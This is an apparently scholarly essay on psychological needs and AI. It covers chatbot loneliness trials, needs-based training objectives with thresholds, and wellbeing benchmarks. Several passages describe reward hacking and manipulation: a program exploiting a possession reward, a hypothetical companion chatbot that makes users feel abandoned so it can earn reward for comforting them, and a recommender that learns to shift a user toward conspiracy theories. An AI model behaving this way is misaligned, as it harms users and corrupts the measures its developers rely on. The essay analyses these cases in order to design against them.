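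In another 2025 paper, *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk and different colleagues discussed what follows if chatbots change what their users want. *Socioaffective alignment* concerns how an AI system behaves in a relationship where it partly shapes the user's preferences. A developer cannot simply aim to satisfy preferences that the system helps to create, so the paper suggests basic psychological needs as a better guide. The trial gives this argument some support, because a month with a warm chatbot increased people's interest in AI companionship, whereas a single conversation had no clear effect a month later.

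### Whether chatbots relieve loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence that chatbots help lonely people. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot built on GPT-3, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about 7 points after talking to either the chatbot or a person. It did not change reliably after watching YouTube, and it rose by about 5 points after doing nothing. The groups were small, with 54 people talking to the chatbot and 46 to a person.

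A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, suggests why the chatbot helped. A friendly companion built on GPT-4 reduced loneliness by 8.7 points. The same model reduced it by only 2.1 points when researchers instructed it to be formal and unemotional, and not at all when they restricted it to tasks such as arithmetic and grammar. People who used the companion felt much more *heard*, meaning it seemed to listen with attention, empathy and respect. Feeling heard accounted for more of the difference in loneliness than how well the chatbot managed the conversation.

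De Freitas and colleagues also had people talk to a GPT-4 companion every day for a week. Average loneliness fell from 36.6 to 30.7 during each day's conversation, but there is little sign that the relief lasted until the next day. A control group, who only rated their loneliness once a day, averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. So before talking to the chatbot each day, users seem to have been no less lonely than the control group. Loneliness fell over the week in both groups, and no faster among the chatbot users.

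Longer trials measured loneliness after several weeks instead of right after a conversation. Fang, Liu and colleagues gave people GPT-4o in text or voice form, with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (University of British Columbia, 2026) reports a trial with students in their first semester. Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*).

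| Trial | Participants | Length | Comparison | Loneliness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | 296 | 2 weeks | Texting another student, or writing a one-sentence journal entry | Lower only after texting a student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Word games | No overall difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Different versions of the chatbot | No significant difference |
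| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Different versions of the chatbot | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 4 weeks | Carrying on as usual | Higher with AI |

Fang and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues mainly compared chatbots with one another, so their trials provide weak evidence about whether using a chatbot is better than not using one. Fang and colleagues reported small differences between voice and text and between topics in the first version of their paper, but in the revised version they found no significant effect of format or topic.

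The students in the Canadian trial enjoyed talking to the chatbot. Fisher's *The human advantage we’re not leveraging* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the relief it gave was "not durable enough" to change how lonely they felt overall. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that texting another student reduced loneliness by about 9%. New students may benefit from this more than most people, because a stranger in the same year could become a friend.

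The French trial is the clearest case of people liking something that left them worse off. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that participants enjoyed the conversations. But compared with the control group, they ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. Fréget suggested that a conversation with AI may sometimes prolong brooding and leave a person slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody.

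The trial measured the effect of asking people to have these conversations, which many of them might never have had otherwise. People who turn to a chatbot because they are lonely could respond differently. Osmonbekov also describes a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. Some of them might have become less lonely anyway, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. But chatbots might help people who would otherwise be alone and harm people who would otherwise be with friends. Researchers could test this by comparing the effects on people who have very little company and people who have plenty.

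Heavy chatbot users tend to be lonelier, but it is hard to tell whether use leads to loneliness or the reverse. In Fang and colleagues' trial, average use ranged from about 1 to 28 minutes a day, and people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier and socialised less. Loneliness may have led them to use it more. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found some evidence for both directions. People who increased their chatbot use became more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected tended to use chatbots more later.

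### Whether a machine can meet the need for relatedness

Suppose the widower who no longer wants visitors starts talking to a chatbot every evening. After some months, he says he feels close to it and is not lonely any more. Whether the chatbot has met his need depends on whether people need to *feel* close to someone or to matter to someone who can care about them.

The case for felt closeness starts from SDT, which treats relatedness as an experience. If feeling heard by a chatbot does for the widower what feeling heard by a friend once did, then the chatbot is a new satisfier for his need. De Freitas and colleagues' results fit this view, since people felt less lonely even when they knew they were talking to a machine. In the GPT-3 experiment, another 32 people wrongly believed that the chatbot was a person, and their loneliness fell by about 10 points. Nobody was caring about them during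 the conversation, so short-term relief cannot require actual care.

One argument for mutual care is that a friend also cares about the widower outside the conversation. If she hears that he has stopped eating, she may worry about him and bring him soup. De Freitas and colleagues' GPT-4 companion checked on people who had been silent for two minutes, but only because the researchers had programmed it to. The widower also has nobody to look after, and Vansteenkiste and colleagues suggest that giving care may be part of relatedness. Baumeister and Leary's need to belong likewise requires care on both sides. On this view, the widower, like the man whose friends only want his money, lacks something important even though he feels loved.

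Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, told Osmonbekov that talking to a chatbot does not create a meaningful sense of connection "because, in the end, there's nothing there". Someone who thinks connection is a matter of feeling close could reply that some users plainly do feel connected. But if connection requires mutual care, those users could still lack a relationship, because the chatbot cannot care about them. This objection would not apply to a machine that could.

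Feeling close to a chatbot may also not be enough to meet the need for relatedness as SDT defines it, because that definition includes the experience of mattering to others. A widower who believes that his chatbot cannot care may feel close to it without feeling that he matters to it. Part of his need is then unmet, even if the need is only for an experience.

Under either view, the widower might seek less human company over the following months. Baumeister and Leary expected people to seek fewer new friends once they had enough, so a drop in human contact does not by itself show that his need is unmet. The views differ on how well he is likely to do. If the need is for felt closeness and the chatbot keeps providing it, he should be less lonely between conversations as well as just after them, and his mood and health should improve much as they would with a friend. If the need is for mutual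 care, each conversation may comfort him for a while, but he is likely to keep doing badly in the long run, especially if the chatbot takes up time he would have spent with people.

The trials so far fit the view that relatedness requires mutual care better than the view that it requires only felt closeness. Chatbots relieved loneliness for a short time, made little difference after two or three weeks, and increased it over four weeks in the French trial. But the chatbots may have failed because the feeling of closeness faded. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale, and it fell faster with the warmer versions. A better chatbot might sustain both the feeling and the relief. The trials are therefore fairly good evidence that the chatbots tested did not meet most people's need for relatedness within a month, but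 they do not settle what that need is.

To settle whether felt closeness is enough, researchers would have to follow people who have little human contact and still feel close to a chatbot after a year or more. They could compare these people's health and their mood between conversations with the health and mood of two other groups: equally isolated people who do not use a chatbot, and people who have made a new friend. If the chatbot users did as well as the people with a new friend, that would be strong evidence that felt closeness is enough.

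*Living with AI Companions* (2026) comes closest to such a study. It followed users of Character.AI, a companion service, for about a year. Using a companion for longer predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with other people. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers adjusted for dropout, but that cannot fully replace the missing answers. The study also wasn't limited to isolated people, so many participants may have had friends to lose touch with.

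The widower has hardly any human contact for a chatbot to displace. If he would otherwise sit alone, De Freitas and colleagues' results suggest that talking to a chatbot will make his evening less lonely. But if a neighbour would visit him, or if loneliness would eventually lead him to phone an old friend, talking to the chatbot could keep him from a relationship that would help him more.

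## Turning needs into an objective

If chatbots can change what people want, developers have a reason to train them to meet people's needs instead. But developers would first have to express those needs as a score that training can raise.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the usual approach *preferentist*. Developers assume that preferences represent people's values well enough and that a single number can capture those preferences. They then train the system to raise that number. More is always better under such a score, and a high mark on one quality can make up for a low mark on another.

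A score based on needs would have a threshold for each need. Gains above the threshold would count for less, or for nothing, and plenty of one need would not make up for a lack of another. The simplest formula is:

shortfall = max(0, *t* − *x*)

Here *t* is the threshold, *x* is the person's level, and "max" means the larger of the two values, so a surplus counts as zero. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which of two jobs to take. One is freelance work from a remote cottage, with great freedom and hardly any company. The other is an ordinary office job near friends. With invented scores and a threshold of 0.6 for every need, the jobs compare as follows:

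| | Autonomy | Competence | Relatedness | Sum | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cottage | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| B: office | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0 |

The cottage has the higher sum, but the office job has the smaller total shortfall, because it meets all three needs while the cottage leaves relatedness 0.4 short.

This resembles Clark Hull's idea that animals act to correct deficits. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes a mathematical version, in which an agent tries to reduce the gap between its present state and a stable one. The gap can include both deficit and excess, which suits food because overeating is also harmful, or only one of them. The shortfall formula includes only deficit.

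### Choosing which need to meet

The choice is harder when no option meets every need. A developer could minimise the total shortfall, raise the worst-met need as far as possible, or rank the needs and satisfy them strictly in order. Each rule sometimes gives a bad answer. In this table, the three numbers are levels of autonomy, competence and relatedness, and the ranking puts them in that order:

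| Rule | Option it selects | Option it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest total shortfall | 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.43, 0.43, 0.43 |
| Worst need first | 0.31, 0.31, 0.31 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 |
| Strict priority | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.59, 0.6, 0.6 |

Minimising the total shortfall leaves someone almost friendless to reduce it from 0.51 to 0.5. Putting the worst-met need first gives up two needs that were fully met for a gain of 0.01 in the third. Strict priority does the most damage, because a shortfall of 0.01 in autonomy outweighs the near-total loss of competence and relatedness. It also requires a ranking, and self-determination theory doesn't rank its three needs.

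Squaring each shortfall before adding them up reverses all three choices. In the first row, the squares add up to 0.25 for the selected option and about 0.09 for the rejected one. Squaring makes one large shortfall count for more than several small ones without giving it absolute priority. But cubing would do the same more strongly, and no theory of needs specifies which power to use.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, would rather avoid a fixed threshold. They argue that designers may not know the right threshold in advance, that a gradual decline in priority may suit their aims better than a sudden stop, and that it may be closer to how people value things. One of their functions gives diminishing credit for gains and growing penalties for losses:

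- *f*(*x*) = ln(*cx* + 1) when *x* is above zero
- *f*(*x*) = 1 − exp(−*cx*) otherwise

Here *c* sets the scale. If the zero point is the old threshold of 0.6 and *c* is 1, the office job still scores higher than the cottage, 0.10 to 0.03. But if the cottage's autonomy and competence rise from 0.9 to 1.0, its score rises to 0.18, above the office job's, although it offers no more company than before. A gradual function therefore lets a large enough surplus in one need make up for a shortfall in another.

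### Sharing between people

A developer also has to decide how to weigh one person's needs against another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through a case in which one person lacks 500 kilocalories a day, another lacks 1,000, and only 600 are available:

| Rule | First person gets | Second person gets | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in proportion to need | 200 | 400 | 300 and 600 |
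| Equalise the shortfalls | 50 | 550 | 450 and 450 |
| Meet as many needs in full as possible | 500 | 100 | 0 and 900 |

The total shortfall is 900 in every row, so we can't choose between them by minimising it. Sharing in proportion still leaves the hungrier person lacking twice as much as the other, which seems unfair. Equalising the shortfalls avoids this, but it can require *levelling down*, which means withholding food from one person even when nobody else can use it.

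The rules give very different results if the hungrier person has parasites and absorbs only a fifth of what she eats:

- Getting the shortfalls as close to equal as possible gives her all 600, and leaves shortfalls of 500 and 880.
- Minimising the total gives her 100, and leaves shortfalls of 0 and 980.
- Minimising the sum of squares gives her about 288, and leaves shortfalls of about 188 and 942.

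Squaring is close to *weighted priority*, a principle that the philosopher Roger Crisp defends, under which a gain counts for more when it goes to someone in greater need. If the weights stay proportional to the original shortfalls, each kilocalorie for the person who lacks 1,000 counts twice as much as one for the person who lacks 500. Without parasites, she would then get all 600 and end up with a smaller shortfall than the other person (400 against 500). To avoid this, the weights have to fall as people's needs shrink. Squaring does this automatically, because reducing a shortfall of *s* by a tiny amount is worth 2*s* per unit.

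Weighted priority still allows many small needs to outweigh a grave one. If needing a kidney transplant is a shortfall of 100 and a mild headache is a shortfall of 1, their squares are 10,000 and 1, so curing 10,001 headaches would come before the transplant. Crisp would set trivial needs aside until the serious ones have been dealt with, but he admits that everything then depends on which needs count as trivial. Nicole Hassoun, another philosopher, would also give credit for the number of people a policy helps, which makes the headaches count for even more.

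This problem could be severe for a chatbot with a hundred million users, since a tiny benefit to each could outweigh almost any harm to a few. Software can talk to everyone at once, so conversation isn't scarce the way food is, but users of the same model share its general manner. If a warmer manner relieved isolated people and drew others away from their friends, the developer would have to weigh one group's relatedness against the other's.

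### Needs that absorb everything

Medical needs may have no practical limit. New treatments keep appearing, and a health service could spend its whole budget on dialysis and transplants and still have patients to treat. Critics conclude that an obligation to meet needs would demand unlimited resources, especially if it extends to everyone in the world.

The usual reply is that needs can matter a great deal without overriding everything else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers such as David Copp and Gillian Brock let the weight of a need depend on the resources available, the relationships between the people involved and the burden on whoever has to help. This is sensible, but it means a shortfall alone doesn't determine what anyone should do. A developer would have to include the burden of helping in the formula and decide how much is too much.

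A threshold limits a goal only if the system can reach that threshold. Suppose the widower's relatedness stays close to 0.3 whatever a chatbot does. Under a formula that counts only his shortfall, the chatbot has never done enough, and even a tiny improvement would justify taking up all his evenings. A limit on time or effort would prevent this, but that limit would have to come from outside the theory of needs.

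### Bounded goals in AI research

AI researchers already have a practical reason to stop training before a score gets too high. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes experiments in which a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement and smaller reward models were trained on its labels. As training raised an AI's score from a smaller model, its score from the gold model improved for a while and then often fell.

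*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that capping the reward substantially reduces this kind of failure. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a related method, in which researchers find the point where further gains stop being real and train the model only up to that point. These limits mark where a score becomes unreliable, which may not be where a person's need is met. If a relatedness score became unreliable above 0.5, a developer could not safely train towards 0.6, even if that was the level at which people had enough.

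*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) comes closer to a needs objective. Its method maximizes one quality, such as helpfulness, and requires others only to reach a threshold. To choose a threshold for harmlessness, the researchers scored replies from −36 to 0 and had GPT-4 judge them. GPT-4 judged over 90% of replies scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so −12 was a reasonable threshold. With a harmlessness threshold in place, the method beat the best competing method by 22.3% in GPT-4's comparisons of helpfulness.

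GPT-4 can judge whether a reply is harmless by reading it, but the same procedure would not produce a threshold for relatedness, because nobody can tell from a reply whether the user will have enough company next month. Some thresholds have even less to do with what is enough. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) set one at 70% of the way from the original model's average score to the best score available.

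These methods also apply their thresholds to averages. If the threshold for relatedness is 0.6 and two users score 0.9 and 0.3, their average appears to meet it, although the lonelier user is 0.3 short. A needs objective has to calculate each person's shortfall before combining them, so that one person's surplus doesn't offset another's shortfall.

Another approach is to skip the training and tell a language model to keep several things within limits. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model had to keep one or two quantities near a target for 100 steps, despite random rises and falls. It received separate penalties for too much and too little of each.

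Both models largely succeeded with one quantity. With two, they often did well at first and then pushed one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini ended 10,978 units above a target of 100, with a tolerance of 10. By then it was losing about 110,000 points a step for the excess, while the most it had earned for consuming more was 325. In a separate test with two quantities that gave diminishing returns, a written hint to balance them helped but did not prevent failures.

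These were small models from 2024, so today's models may do much better. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also give examples of failures rather than a failure rate. The models earned a point for every unit they consumed, which may have encouraged them to consume too much. Still, the test suggests that developers should check long interactions, because a model can follow a limit for dozens of steps before going wrong.

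### Finding what meets a need

A formula for shortfalls doesn't specify how a system can reduce them, and the same satisfier can suit one person but not another. Joining a choir might give one widower friends and a sense of skill but leave another feeling incompetent and lonelier than before.

To learn these differences, a system would need information about what happened to each person. Ratings arrive within seconds, but the effect on a need may take weeks to appear. Someone who has ten conversations a day and fills in a questionnaire once a month has about 300 conversations between questionnaires. Their job, family and health may also affect their answers, so it would be very hard to work out which conversations made a difference. Pooling data from many users would help to find what works on average, but it could overlook what doesn't work for a particular person, such as the widower who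 hates singing.

Measurement error causes further trouble near a threshold. Suppose the threshold is again 0.6 and a system has to choose between these options:

| | Measured levels | Measured shortfall | Chance that all three needs are really met | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.61, 0.61, 0.61 | 0 | 19% | 0.05 |
| D | 0.9, 0.9, 0.58 | 0.02 | 34% | 0.03 |

C looks better because it has no measured shortfall. The last two columns assume that errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each of C's needs then has a 58% chance of really being above the threshold, so the chance that all three are is 0.58 × 0.58 × 0.58, or about 19%. D is the better choice because only one of its needs is in doubt. A developer could avoid this mistake by minimising the expected shortfall, but would first have to find out how large the errors are. That is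 difficult with questionnaires, because some errors come from people's answering habits and don't average out.

### Gaming the measure

Christian (2025) recounts in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* that the economist Joshua Gans offered his daughter a dollar each time she helped her younger brother use the toilet, and she began force-feeding him water to earn more. AI systems exploit rewards in similar ways. In the 1990s, researchers gave a football-playing program a small reward for taking possession of the ball, and it learned to collect the reward many times a second by vibrating its paddle.

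Gans's daughter increased a need to be rewarded for meeting it. A companion chatbot could do the same if its developer rewarded every fall in loneliness and ignored every rise. It could say something that made a user feel abandoned, lowering relatedness from 0.6 to 0.4, then comfort the user back to 0.6 and earn a reward of 0.2. If the developer also penalized increases in the shortfall at the same rate, the total reward for this cycle would be zero. Scoring the average shortfall over time would be better still, because the time the user spent feeling abandoned would then lower the system's score.

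Neither change stops a system from altering the answers. One statement in the questionnaire is about being excluded from a group. A chatbot could lower a user's agreement with it by helping them join the group, persuading them that the group already likes them, or talking them out of wanting to belong. The score could be the same in all three cases.

Developers could add other evidence, such as how often the user sees friends. But if that evidence became part of the training score, a chatbot could learn to arrange frequent, pointless meetings. It would be safer to keep some evidence out of training and use it only to check the results. If questionnaire scores rose for months while users saw less of their friends and slept worse, developers would have reason to suspect that the users' lives had not improved.

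### Systems that change what people want

Preferences are even easier for a system to alter than reports about needs. As *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out, a developer who aims only to satisfy expressed preferences cannot tell a system that respects users' choices from one that has shaped them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how training can encourage this. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if a recommender system shows him some, he will start to believe them and want more. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, because he dislikes it, and earns 100 each time after that. After three steps it is ahead by −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 points. Nobody has told the system to change Bob, but over three or more steps it scores best by doing so.

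Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for a person whose preferences may change, and find a fault in each:

| What counts | Main fault |
|---|---|
| The person's view at each moment | Changing the person can pay, as with Bob |
| Their view at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Their view at the start | They may be locked into preferences they would have outgrown |
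| The views they would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop beyond those views |
| Their view at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Their view of the next step only | Short-term tricks such as clickbait can still pay |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change the person |
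| Every possible view, each of which must find the AI no worse than its absence | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable option |

An objective based on needs comes closest to choosing one standard as correct. Its advantage over one based on preferences is that, if Bob's needs don't depend on what he wants, making him want conspiracy theories doesn't improve his true score. His measured score could still rise, because he may feel close to his fellow believers and answer the questionnaire more favourably.

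AI can change needs as well as wants. Human and Watkins (2022) observe that technologies and people shape each other, and that AI systems are already creating needs that earlier generations did not have. The clearest cases are changes in satisfiers. If employers come to expect more work than a clerk can do without AI, she will need AI to keep her job, just as people need the internet to claim benefits once the benefits office has closed.

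A developer could also reduce shortfalls by making people dependent on its product. Suppose two people both have a relatedness of 0.7, one through friends and the other only through a chatbot. Neither has a shortfall now. If there is a 20% chance that the chatbot service will close and leave its user at 0.1, a shortfall of 0.5, the user's expected future shortfall is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Counting future shortfalls would therefore give a system some reason to help people keep more than one satisfier, unless its developer expected to stay in business for ever.

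### Needs and rival targets

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) divides the difficulty of setting a target for AI into three problems: deciding what the target should be, finding out what people want and what effects actions will have, and dealing with a target that changes. All the alternatives to raw preferences face these problems to some degree. An example from Carroll and colleagues shows how the alternatives differ. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to forget that and order fast food.

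*Informed preferences* are what Alice would want if she knew the relevant facts and had thought about them. This target works well if she has forgotten what her doctor told her. But she may know all the facts and have changed her mind, which is why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call informed preferences a partial solution. People's preferences also drift, and adapt to what is available, without becoming better informed. The widower may know how lonely he is and still not want visitors, so needs are a better guide for him.

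*Values* are usually deeper and more stable than preferences. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) criticizes standard training for treating all feedback alike, whether it reflects a moral commitment or a passing taste. Separating the two would be an improvement, but Alice may value both her health and her freedom to change her mind without having a fixed rate of exchange between them. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not use a strict objective function. One of his alternatives is a *partial ordering*, which leaves some options unranked. When it does, an assistant could ask Alice instead of calculating an answer. A partial ordering could also be used for the three needs, since nobody has shown how much autonomy would make up for a given loss of relatedness.

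*Overall well-being* includes everything that matters to how Alice's life goes, such as the pleasure of the meal and the years she might lose. It is the most complete target but the hardest to specify, because developers would have to choose whether to define it as pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of goods. It also has no natural stopping point, so a system designed to maximise Alice's well-being would have a reason to interfere with every meal, whereas one designed to meet her needs could leave her alone unless the food seriously endangered her health.

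Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI should instead aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A good assistant might remind Alice of her earlier request and then place the order. Their proposal is more about how to behave than about what is good for anyone, so the negotiators would still need some view of people's interests, and needs could be part of it.

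Needs also leave a great deal undecided. Once Alice has enough of everything on the list, they give no reason to choose one film over another, and her preferences are a perfectly good guide. This suggests using needs as a floor:

1. Consider only the options that leave no need below its threshold, and choose the one the person most prefers.
2. If every option leaves some need unmet, choose the one with the smallest shortfall, by whichever formula the developer has adopted.

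This looks more promising than maximising either preferences or needs alone, and methods like the one in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* already have roughly the right form. But a floor can still override a reasonable choice. The philosopher James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who would rather have a bigger library than exercise equipment, although exercise is a need and a bigger library is not. If the scholars were short of exercise, step 1 would rule out the library, which Griffin thought would be odd. The conflict is easy to avoid here, because the equipment is only one satisfier and the scholars can go for a walk instead. If they had preferred the library to their only supply of insulin, the floor would be much easier to defend.

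## Needs in AI design, testing and company rules

A minimum standard for meeting people's needs is useful only if developers know what those needs are and can tell when a system leaves one unmet. In 2022, Watkins and Human called for "needs-aware" AI, in which developers choose the needs a system should serve before building it, and the system later checks whether it has served them. In their longer paper, Human and Watkins criticise AI researchers who talk about serving needs without defining them. Some of these researchers hope that people will tell a chatbot what they need. That assumes people can separate their needs from wants, which the widower who no longer wants visitors may be unable to do.

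The longer paper lists seven barriers:

1. Nobody agrees on what a need is. Health care alone has at least five interpretations.
2. Needs overlap with values, rights, wants and motives, which makes them hard to model separately.
3. People confuse needs with satisfiers.
4. Few measures show what someone needs or whether they have it.
5. Companies can succeed commercially with AI that has no information about its users' needs.
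6. Laws, standards and policies say little about needs.
7. Philosophers, psychologists, health researchers and computer scientists study needs separately.

The first barrier remains, but it matters less than it seems. Human and Watkins ask only for a clear working definition in each use, not a universal one, and a developer could adopt SDT's today. They probably overstated the fourth barrier, since SDT's standard questionnaire dates from 2014. Developers still lack a threshold and a way to detect an unmet need from a conversation. The last three barriers have weakened a little. Companies now publish rules about users' well-being, and in October 2025 a workshop at MIT brought together 80 experts from more than 40 institutions to design tests of AI. But those rules and tests are mostly about well-being or "flourishing", and seldom about needs.

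Human and Watkins also make a technical suggestion, which is to supplement regression with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's formulas for necessity and sufficiency. Suppose researchers pick 100 lonely people at random to join a choir and compare them with 100 who don't join. After a year, 60 of the singers and 45 of the others are no longer lonely. If the choir never keeps anyone lonely, it made the difference for about 15 people:

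- The probability that the choir was *necessary* for a singer who recovered is 15/60, or 25%. The other 75% would have recovered anyway.
- The probability that it would have been *sufficient* for someone who stayed lonely without it is 15/55, or about 27%.

We can use the first figure to answer a question close to Colton's, about what would have happened if the person had gone without. A regression would show only that recovery was 15 points more common among singers. The calculation is wrong if the choir makes some people lonelier, as it might for the widower who hates singing. The choir is also only a satisfier, so even a figure of 100% would not show that people in general need choirs.

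### Design methods

Dorian Peters, Rafael Calvo and Richard Ryan, one of SDT's founders, introduced a design method based on SDT in *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* (2018). Designers who use the method, called METUX ("motivation, engagement and thriving in user experience"), consider autonomy, competence and relatedness at six levels, from a person's decision to adopt a technology to its effects on society. The task and behaviour levels are easy to confuse. A *task* is something a person does with the technology, such as counting steps, while a *behaviour* is the wider activity that the task supports, such as exercise.

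Suppose a messaging app adds a button that has a chatbot draft replies to friends. A designer could work through the six levels for a user called Ana:

| Level | What might happen | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Ana turns the button on herself, or the app turns it on for her | More autonomy if she chose it, less if she didn't |
| Interface | She can easily edit a draft or ask for another | More autonomy and competence |
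| Task: answering a message | She sends a good reply in seconds | More competence |
| Behaviour: keeping in touch | She answers more friends but writes little of what she sends | Relatedness could rise or fall |
| Life | Months later, she sees more of her friends, or finds it hard to talk without a draft | All three needs could rise or fall |
| Society | People stop trusting that their friends wrote their own messages | Less relatedness, even for people who never use the button |

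A company that tested only the interface and the task would conclude that the button was a success. The Claude users who said "it wasn't me" about messages they had sent had also found the task easy, but their regret was about the relationship. Designers can use SDT to decide what to look for at each level, and researchers have adapted its questionnaires to several levels. METUX doesn't specify what to do when the levels conflict, for example if the button helps Ana but makes her friends trust messages less. A survey of users would also leave out those friends.

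Many designers use a longer list of needs. Desmet and Fokkinga found that their design students relied on Maslow's five groups, which the researchers thought too broad to guide a design. Their paper, *Beyond Maslow's Pyramid* (2020), offers thirteen needs instead, with four sub-needs to illustrate each: autonomy, beauty, comfort, community, competence, fitness, impact, morality, purpose, recognition, relatedness, security and stimulation. A designer profiles which needs a product meets and which it harms, then tries to meet the first group better, meet more needs, or reduce the harm. High-heeled shoes, for example, may be elegant but uncomfortable.

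Desmet and Fokkinga took their thirteen needs from six existing lists and Maslow's writings, using five criteria adapted from Baumeister and Leary. A need had to be universal, not derive from another need, promote well-being when met, cause illness or disturbed behaviour when unmet, and affect many kinds of behaviour in many situations. The two researchers settled disagreements by discussion and did not test the list on anyone. Deciding whether one need derives from another evidently takes a great deal of judgement. SDT's defenders apply the same criterion but treat meaning and self-esteem as results of SDT's three needs, whereas Desmet and Fokkinga include purpose and recognition as needs in their own right.

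How Ana's button is judged depends on the list of needs. Convenience is not a need in SDT, so a button that saves effort but weakens her skill at conversation harms a need for the sake of something she merely likes. Under the longer list, convenience is part of comfort, so the button meets one need but harms another. Nearly every chatbot would meet a need under that list, because nearly all of them save people effort.

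Desmet and Fokkinga go further, claiming that every positive experience comes from meeting a psychological need. In their example, a water gun meets the need for stimulation. If they are right, any product people enjoy meets a need, so their list cannot separate needs from wants. The list is still a good checklist, since a designer who thought only about SDT's three needs might forget security. But it mainly gives designers a vocabulary, and a company could use it to describe almost any popular feature as meeting a need.

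### What the tests of models measure

Designers can use these methods before a product exists. Since 2025, researchers have also built benchmarks, or standard tests, for how finished models treat people. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested six behaviours that they think support users' agency, such as asking clarifying questions. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which covers seven parts of a good life. The company Building Humane Technology made HumaneBench. According to Rumage (2025), it has eight principles, and those on meaningful choice, human capabilities and healthy relationships resemble SDT's three needs. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes the newest and largest of the four benchmarks.

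| Benchmark | What each model faces | Who or what grades it | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanAgencyBench | 3,000 single messages | OpenAI's o3 | 25 |
| Flourishing AI Benchmark | 1,229 questions | Answer keys and AI judges | 28 |
| HumaneBench | 800 scenarios, under three sets of instructions | Three AI models | 15 |
| ImpactBench | 4,854 conversations with simulated users | An AI judge | 10 |

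Sturgeon and colleagues define agency as a person's capacity to shape their future by acting willingly. This is closer to Doyal and Gough's autonomy, the capacity to deliberate and choose, than to SDT's, the experience of acting willingly. The difference matters in one of the study's six sets of messages, where a simulated user asks the model to make a major decision, such as whether to quit a job, and promises to follow its advice. A model scores well if it hands the decision back. Under SDT, though, someone who willingly follows an adviser she trusts is acting autonomously, and refusing to advise her could frustrate her.

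In another set, the user has an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, that conflicts with a conventional one, such as money. A model scores well if it helps the user act on the odd value. This respects the user's wishes, but under a theory of welfare needs, it would also matter what the money was for. If the model helped a man buy a car with a palindromic number plate and this left him unable to pay his rent, it would have put a want ahead of a need.

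The Flourishing AI Benchmark draws on the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. VanderWeele looked for things that nearly everyone wants and that people value for their own sake, such as happiness, health and close relationships. His theory of well-being therefore relies partly on what people want. Hilliard and colleagues added faith and spirituality, citing research in which people active in a church tended to flourish. But VanderWeele treats religious community as one path to flourishing, alongside work and family, not as a main part of it. In terms of needs, a congregation is a satisfier, perhaps for relatedness. The benchmark therefore makes the mistake Human and Watkins warned about. This affects the results, in which OpenAI's o3 had the highest overall score, 72 out of 100, but scored only 43 for faith.

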